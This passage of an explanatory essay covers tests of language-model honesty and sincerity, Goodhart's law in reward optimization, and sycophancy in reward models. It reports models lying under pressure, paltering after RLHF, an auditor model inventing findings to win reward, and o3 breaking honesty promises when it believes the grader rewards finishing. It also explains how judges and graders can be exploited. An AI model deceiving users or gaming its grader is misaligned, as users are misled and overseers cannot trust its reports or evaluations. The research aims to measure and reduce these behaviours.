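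The developer knows who stayed at the hotel, but nobody has comparable records of who meant their condolences, so annotators would have to supply the labels. The classifier would then learn what sounds sincere to annotators, just as emotion recognizers learn which emotions observers perceive.

An LLM judge needs to reason about what a speaker believes, though it doesn't need labeled lies. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *Assertion and Belief* with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that such a sentence may be true but is absurd to assert. The speaker expresses a belief and then denies having it. Zheng and colleagues built 200 of these sentences and asked 12 language models whether each made sense when said sincerely. The models generally accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more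 often than contradictions, as people do.

The models also responded to context. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 without. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether these answers came from reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model which sentences it could say if it had certain evidence and beliefs, and separately what evidence and beliefs a speaker must have to say each sentence. A model that understood others by imagining itself in their place would give matching answers, but the two sets didn't match. Some models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models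 learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The experiment didn't include sincerity ratings, but an LLM judge might similarly recognize the kinds of sentence people call insincere without working out what the speaker believes.

### Whether a language model can be sincere

Some philosophers think that a language model has no states for its words to match. *Are language models rational?* (2024) illustrates the worry with a dictionary. People learn about the world from it, but it doesn't seem to know anything. The paper grants that a model's internal states represent things and asks whether any of them are beliefs. A false belief is defective, but other representations don't have to be true; someone who imagines a dragon, for example, hasn't made a mistake.

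Tiehen makes the related argument, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, that language models can't perform speech acts because they can't understand other minds. On this view, understanding other minds requires understanding causal relations, which the models can't learn or understand. *AI assertion* sets two requirements for assertion: the system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. Models that have only been pretrained fail the first requirement. Mallory (2023) compares conversations with chatbots to games of make-believe, but argues that people can still learn from them, much as they learn from scientific instruments.

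If any of these arguments is right, a chatbot is more like the actor than the liar, and it is a mistake to call its reply sincere or insincere. A sincerity score would then be invalid in Borsboom and colleagues' sense, because the attribute it is supposed to measure doesn't exist. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds serious objections to the view that chatbots can make assertions, but argues that the case for that view is too serious to dismiss.

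Other researchers count a system as having a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behavior well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied this definition in an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets at stated odds. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

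For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation. Weaker models did much worse. So when a capable model reports a high probability of kidney disease, its decisions and bets usually fit that probability. The experiment covers only yes-or-no questions about facts, and the inferred beliefs changed while the models reasoned, so a belief may be specific to one conversation and not to the model as a whole. The experiment still gives researchers something to compare with a model's statements, though it provides no evidence about whether a model can be glad.

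The developer could also be the sincere or insincere party, since it trained the chatbot to write "I'm so glad you told me" and offers it to the public. Carl Bergstrom and a coauthor take a similar position on bullshit. According to *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the two define it for language models by the designers' intent, because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense.

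Treating the developer as the one who is sincere or insincere works fairly well for commitments. If a chatbot promises to keep a conversation private, the company can intend to keep that promise, and its data practices are evidence of whether it does. This approach works badly for expressions of gladness, because usually nobody at the company has read the message. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy for someone else also fails to settle who is responsible for what it says. Responsibility then seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

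### Comparing a statement with a belief

If a model has functional beliefs, researchers can test its honesty without judging how its replies sound. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with about 1,500 examples, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has four steps:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example in a press statement.
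2. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. An LLM judge reads each reply and identifies which answer it gives, if any. Vague statements like "some people say" don't count as an answer.
4. A program compares the answers. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model lied. If the belief contradicts the facts, the model was inaccurate.

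Suppose two models both write in a press statement that the poverty rate was 4 percent, when it was 11.4 percent. When asked neutrally, one model answers 11.4 percent and the other answers 4 percent. The first model lied, while the second was wrong but honest. A judge that read only the press statements could not tell them apart, however earnest or hesitant the wording. In MASK, the LLM judge only identifies what a reply claims, which is visible in the text, and never rates sincerity. The researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, and their results agreed with the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time.

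Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025 but are now old. Among ten prominent ones, the share of examples containing a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A sincerity score based on factual accuracy would therefore have ranked many of these models in the wrong order.

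MASK doesn't measure omissions, so the dinner guest would pass. It also doesn't count evasive replies as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. The researchers designed the situations to produce an intent to mislead but didn't check whether the model had one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt, one of which asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that does so may resemble Moran's student more than a liar. Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play for this reason, and report that models often acknowledged the lies when asked afterward.

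### An index of indifference to truth

MASK looks for statements that contradict a belief, but Frankfurt's bullshitter may say things that have little connection to any belief. Liang and colleagues designed their Bullshit Index to measure this. They estimate a model's belief by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability, *p*, that the model assigns to a statement being true. They then record whether the model claims that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0) when it talks to a user. With *r* as the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements,

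Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|.

For example, a user asks an assistant whether each of ten phones supports 5G. The assistant is 90 percent sure that five of them do and 10 percent sure that the others do. If it claims 5G for only the first five, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims 5G for those five and four of the others, *r* falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. An assistant that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have an *r* of −1 and an index of 0, because its claims would still depend closely on its beliefs. A low index is therefore a sign of sincerity only if *r* is positive.

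Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on judgments of which replies people like. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. The models played a shopping assistant with private information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

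| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to what the model reported, not to confusion about the truth, because its estimated beliefs stayed much more accurate than its claims. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of replies the top satisfaction rating.

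"Indifference" may be slightly too strong a word, because the trained model still claimed the feature less often when the product lacked it. The index also can't distinguish a speaker who doesn't care about the truth from one who says yes whenever there is any chance of being right. The difference hardly matters to a customer, but a developer trying to fix the model would want to know which it is. The experiment used small models and one kind of reward, so the effect may be larger or smaller with other training.

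The study also shows how much harder it is to identify insincerity from the text. Liang and colleagues had an LLM judge label four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to mislead). All four became more common after RLHF, and paltering rose the most, by 57.8 percent. But when people labeled the same forms, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.03 to 0.18, barely above chance. The LLM judge matched the majority's label in 70 to 90 percent of cases, including every case where at least 80 percent of people agreed. In many of the other cases, people had no settled verdict for it to match.

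The paltering label has better support than those agreement figures suggest, because it predicts an outcome outside the text. Liang and colleagues measured how well customers' purchases served them. Holding the other three forms constant, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on their scale before RLHF and 0.89 after. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect. A developer who wants to detect harmful insincerity could reasonably check what happens to the people who believe the replies.

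### Intentions and feelings

Both tests depend on eliciting a belief separately from the statement. Intentions can be tested similarly, because they lead to actions. If a model writes "I'll check the figures before I answer", a log shows whether it did. One broken promise might be a failure rather than insincerity, but if a model regularly promises checks and never runs them, its promises have little connection to its plans.

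Whether a model is sincere about its feelings is much harder to test. A researcher could ask the model neutrally whether it was glad that the user confided in it, but the answer would be another reply shaped by the same training. A match with the original statement would show only consistency. A researcher could also use Smolin and Wilder's method to test whether one inferred number, interpreted as gladness, predicts many different choices by the model. If it did, that would be evidence of a state that works somewhat like gladness, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks that gladness has to be felt.

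People don't have perfect access to their own feelings either. At the end of his book, Frankfurt denies that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know, and concludes that "sincerity itself is bullshit" (reprinted in Harper's, 2008). That seems too pessimistic about people, who can often check what a friend feels against years of behavior. A chatbot's user may have only the conversation to judge by.

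Rewarding a model for passing a sincerity test could make it more honest or teach it insincere replies that the test misses. A developer can avoid part of this problem by training the model to express beliefs about the user's situation instead of feelings of its own. Nobody knows how to verify the feeling in "I'm so glad you told me." But if the model says "That sounds like a hard thing to tell anyone," a researcher can ask it in a separate prompt whether telling someone was hard.

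## Optimization: why a score that works on existing text can fail in training

Sincerity is hard to score even in text that already exists. Expressed warmth is easier to score, but the score may stop being accurate once training favors whatever the judge rates highest. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, where he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

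The name "Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four kinds:

- Regressional: a high score is partly quality and partly luck, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors.
- Extremal: selection leads to replies unlike any on which the developer checked the score.
- Causal: the score and the quality used to rise together for a reason that no longer holds when someone raises the score directly.
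- Adversarial: someone with other goals adapts to the score.

### Choosing the best of 16 replies

Suppose a judge's score is a reply's quality plus an unrelated error. The quality and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer generates 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.
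2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The winning reply therefore scores 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 on average.
4. Quality supplies half of the variance in scores, so it also supplies half of the winner's advantage, or 1.25.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule behind the last step. The expected gain in quality equals the gain in score multiplied by quality's share of the score's variance.

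A perfect judge would have found a reply with a quality of 1.77. The noisy judge, whose correlation with quality is 0.71, gets 71 percent of that. A judge with a correlation of 0.5, roughly what the LLM judges achieved against psychiatric experts on single replies, would gain about 0.88. So a mediocre judge is still useful for selection, but a developer who trusts the noisy judge's score will think the improvement is twice as large as it is. Selecting from more replies still raises quality. The top-scoring reply out of 1,000 has a score of about 4.6 and a quality of 2.3.

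*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of error to choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that it is the easiest of the four to beat because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the example, halving every score gives the right estimate of quality but leaves the replies in the same order, so the developer still picks the same one. The correction changes the choice only if the judge's scores are noisier for some replies than for others.

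### Heavy tails and costly features

The result above holds only if very large errors are very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

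To see why rare errors matter, suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to the judge's score without affecting the reply's quality.

| | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, normal errors only | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Quality, normal errors only | 1.25 | 2.3 |
| Score, with the overrated phrase | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| Quality, with the overrated phrase | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The phrase hardly ever appears among 16 replies, but it appears 63 percent of the time among 1,000, and a reply containing it then nearly always wins, regardless of the rest of the reply. The score more than triples while quality falls. A developer who tested the judge on a few hundred existing replies would probably not have seen the phrase.

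If there were only one such phrase, more sampling would eventually find good replies that contain it. But if the error has a heavy tail, more sampling keeps finding rarer and larger errors, and the quality of the highest-scoring reply drifts back toward the average. A rubric with a maximum score of 7 rules out enormous errors, but a reward model that can output any number doesn't.

Quality can also fall without heavy tails if the feature that the judge rewards is itself harmful. Suppose the judge adds a point for each unit of flattery. If each unit lowers quality by half a point, choosing the reply with the highest score out of 16 still raises quality by 0.62. If each unit lowers quality by one point, the gain is zero, and if by two, quality falls by 1.25. A developer could detect the last two cases before training, because the score would have zero or negative correlation with human ratings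 even on existing replies. It is harder to detect a feature that helps in small amounts and does harm only in larger amounts than existing replies contain.

### Extrapolation, causes and adaptation

In an invented example, volunteers on a support forum write zero to two sympathetic sentences per reply, and each one improves the reply. A judge trained on their replies learns to reward sympathy. The policy then writes six such sentences, which people find suffocating, and gets a higher score than any volunteer, even though the judge scored the volunteers' replies correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because a simple rule fitted the observed range and failed outside it. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship changes, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limit and the gauge reads too low.

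Causal errors can occur well inside the tested range. Gao and colleagues give the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Length then correlates with quality, but adding words doesn't add information. More examples of long answers might not reveal the error, since those answers could be informative too. To find it, a developer has to intervene, for instance by padding a reply with uninformative words and checking whether the score rises.

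The usual illustration of the adversarial kind is a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Reinforcement learning can produce something similar. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. One reward scored how concerning the findings were, and another checked whether the auditor had found a behavior planted in the target's instructions. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

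*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an even simpler case, a toy experiment in which a small model rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and the rating served as the training reward. Most of the 60 runs produced strange results. In one, the model praised its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft" that deserved 10 out of 10.

### The overoptimization curves

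Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a developer can optimize a policy against a reward model before quality falls. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

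They measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gain in gold score followed two curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: gain = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues link *a* mainly to selection on noise and *b* mainly to failures of extrapolation. In both curves, the gold score first rises and then falls, while the score that training targets keeps rising.

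The gain from best-of-n peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2. The KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 148 replies. The gain would return to zero only at around 24 million replies, which no developer would generate for one message. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1).

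Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data for up to 1,000 replies, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain. It can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

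Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address something that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the amount of human feedback affects the curve. In their model, the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and *p* is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of 16 replies has a KL divergence of 1.84, so with plenty of data the limit is 1.92, a little above the 1.77 that a perfect judge would achieve.

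The gain stops growing when *K* reaches the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. The greatest possible gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so it raises the greatest possible gain by only about 40 percent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, this square-root-logarithmic form accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

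All of these experiments use a language model as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues note that this omits a second source of error, the gap between what people choose and what they want. For a warmth reward, this could be the larger of the two, because raters may prefer flattery.

### Whether a good score ever reaches the harmful range

The curves give some reason for optimism, because developers don't have to train past the peak and a better judge moves it further away. In the reinforcement learning experiments, *a* stayed the same for reward models of every size, while *b* shrank as they grew. If *a* is 1, halving *b* from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 400. A developer with the better judge might run out of money or time long before training became harmful. The size of the policy mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost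 the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

This objection is right that overoptimization isn't inevitable at any particular amount of training. But the figure of 400 depends on the formula being accurate and on the judge continuing to fail in the same gradual way. One phrase that the judge overrates would break that second assumption. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

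A developer could test the objection by training past the planned stopping point and saving copies of the policy along the way. People who received the replies would then rate each copy without knowing which one they were rating. If their ratings kept rising with the judge's score well beyond the planned stopping point, that point would be well short of the harmful range for that judge and policy. The judge should also rank pairs of replies from late copies about as accurately as pairs from early ones.

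For this test, the developer would need separate results for the groups where a mistake matters most, as well as an average. A policy could become more pleasant for most users and worse for people in a crisis, and its overall rating would still go up.

### Models that learn to please their grader

The adaptation described so far requires only that training reinforce whatever scores well. A capable model might also infer what its grader rewards and act on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then doing it. A policy that opens every reply with "I'm so sorry" because training reinforced the phrase may be hacking a warmth reward without seeking it. If the policy instead avoids the phrase because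 it predicts that the judge will penalize clichés, it is seeking reward, even if the reply is good.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader behaves like a model that wants to help whenever the grader rewards helping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, proceeded in three steps:

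1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set of documents swapped the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how any model behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.
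3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

Swapping the preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The researchers taught the model these preferences through training rather than stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test. They checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model served.

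They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so most of its gap comes from becoming honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The model's behavior was easy for a developer to improve, but the improvement depended on what the model believed about the grader.

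In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. The researchers didn't test tone, and they expect reward-seeking to vary with context, so a model might seek reward when coding but not when consoling someone, or the other way around.

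Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may not turn every model into a reward-seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect, though it was one person's course project.

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model in which the variety of tasks affects whether training produces reward-seeking. If a habit earns reward on one kind of task, training reinforces it only there. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task, so with enough variety it becomes the dominant strategy even if it starts out very rare.

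Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that expresses such arguments as measurable quantities. It describes the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This complicates training on tone, because the standard remedy for a policy that has learned one stock phrase is to train it on more varied conversations.

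### What slows the separation of score and quality

**Limits on drift.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve quality at any given distance. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest setting the distance limit according to the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, which is more principled than picking a number that seems to work.

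A limit on average drift doesn't prevent rare, large errors. Suppose the original model gives a particular reply once in a million times, and training raises that to once in 100. The KL divergence is about 0.08, less than a twentieth of the divergence from best-of-16. If a judge with no maximum score overrates that reply by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), says in its full title that KL regularization "does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification".

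**Ensembles of judges.** Averaging several judges' scores helps to the extent that their errors differ. The table again uses the best of 16 replies, and each judge's errors have variance 1.

| Judge | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Average of four, unrelated errors | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Average of four, errors correlated at 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.30 |

Four judges that share most of their errors are barely better than one, and LLM judges may well all give high scores to the same kind of sympathetic opening. A more cautious ensemble uses the lowest score instead of the average, so a phrase can inflate the result only if every judge overrates it. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimization.

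**Fresh human labels.** A developer can stop at intervals, have people compare the policy's latest replies, and train a new reward model on their choices. This targets extrapolation directly, because the new reward model is trained on the six sympathetic sentences soon after they appear. By Gao and colleagues' estimate, splitting a run of length *d* into *k* rounds adds *b* × *d* × log *k* to the final quality. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a single run to *d* = 4, which is already past the peak, gains 1.2, while four rounds gain 4.0. The real gain is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that every round works as well as the first, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. New labels also don't correct people's own mistakes. For example, user approval contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

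**A separate judge for evaluation.** A second judge can reveal the separation between score and quality, though it doesn't slow it. In the best-of-16 example, a new judge with unrelated errors would give the winning replies an average score of 1.25, which matches their gain in quality. If its errors correlated at 0.8 with the first judge's, the average would be 2.25, and the developer would mistake most of the inflation for real improvement. The second judge also loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose which version to release. A reward-seeking model may also tailor its replies to whichever grader it infers is present. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could do well on alignment evaluations for this reason, so a different grader is not necessarily an independent check.

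Developers often combine several scores in a weighted sum, so a gain on one quality can offset a loss on another. If warmth and accuracy count equally, a comforting falsehood that gains three points for warmth and loses two for accuracy comes out ahead. A hard constraint prevents this by giving any reply with a false statement the lowest possible reward, regardless of its warmth. Penalties for fabrication in persuasion training follow similar reasoning. But the constraint needs its own judge, and the policy will learn to exploit that judge's errors too. It may also avoid the penalty by making claims too vague to check. Hard constraints are therefore most useful when a program can detect violations, such as an invented order number, and least useful when they require judging another social quality.

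Rosu and Wang's auditor did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target instead of scoring each one alone. They also had to include harmless targets so that the auditor didn't learn to report a problem in every target. With these changes, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger Claude model, and almost never raised a false alarm. For a warmth reward, the equivalent of a harmless target would be a user who wants a train time and no sympathy.

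## How general reward models come to pay for tone

A general reward model can give higher scores for a polite or flattering tone even if its developer never wrote a rubric for tone, because it is trained on people's choices between whole replies, and those choices depend partly on tone. *SteerRM* (2026) reports a small test on an open reward model that had to pick the better of two replies. Adding minor politeness markers to the worse replies lowered its accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent.

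### From a slight preference to a habit

The bias starts with the raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then used these comparisons to predict which reply the rater had chosen. It was right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of being chosen, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percent.

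A reward model learns only which reply won, so it can reward any feature that winning replies share. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows that a few examples can be enough. The researchers added pairs of replies that differed only in formatting to a clean dataset, and labeled the bold or list version as better. The bold pairs made up 0.7 percent of the training pairs and the list pairs 1.4 percent. The reward model then scored bold replies higher 89.0 percent of the time and lists higher 92.5 percent of the time. Real data is rarely this clear-cut, because a reply with a list usually differs from its rival in other ways too.

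A reward model trained on real users' feedback can also learn to favor goodbyes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions, which people tend to give when a conversation is ending. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and it sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges the bias. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user, and 55 percent of raters choose the one that agrees, the gap is log(55/45), or 0.20. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e*^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A policy that agreed half the time before training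 would then agree 88 percent of the time. With a coefficient of 0.05, it would agree 98 percent of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that when training is light and the reward model fits the raters' choices well, the average log odds of raters preferring agreement determine whether the model becomes more or less likely to agree with false beliefs. The average is taken across pairs in which one reply agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it, and it gives extra weight to strong preferences. If 55 percent of raters favor agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but 95 percent favor the correction in the tenth, the average is negative and training shifts the model toward correction. Raters who reliably catch serious errors can therefore offset a slight preference for agreement in many other pairs.

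### Agreement with false beliefs

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interest. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply endorsing the misconception above a plain correction 95 percent of the time. The comparison favored the endorsement, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction came without an explanation. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

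Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet, became less common under best-of-n sampling from an earlier model but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

Shapira and colleagues offer a likely reason for such mixed results. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of questions.

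Reward models probably aren't the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training usually begins by teaching the model to imitate example replies, before any reward model is involved, so the examples may teach some of this behavior.

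### Tests that change one feature at a time

Correlations in preference data can't show whether a reward model responds to flattery or to something that usually accompanies it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore made pairs of replies that differ mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite a reply to add, say, flattery, and then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. For each of five features, they collected 100 pairs and asked three people to judge each pair.

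Four reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5 percent of pairs and the wordier version higher in 60.1 percent. People usually preferred the lists too, and the models' scores differed from the majority's choice in only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the scores differed from people's choices more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

LLM judges picked the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models picked it about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6 percent of individual pairs, which is only somewhat better than the roughly 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

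The reward models' training data contained weaker forms of some of the same biases. When only one of two replies used jargon, raters had chosen that reply 54.4 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on five reward models, most near the top of public rankings, using questions with known answers. To test for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user.

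| Reward model | Favored the user's answer when it was right | Favored the user's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 60% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |

The right column should be zero, since each model had already identified the correct answer. The newer models generally do better than the old one, but none comes close to zero.

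Reward models also favor confident wording. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. *HARVE* (2026) found a similar problem in several of the eight reward models it tested. When the hedges were removed from the worse reply in a pair, one model chose the better reply only 21 percent of the time. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain, regardless of how certain it is.

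Fein and colleagues reduced the reward models' penalty for hedging by finding and removing a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. The same method failed for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

### Style in solutions to math problems

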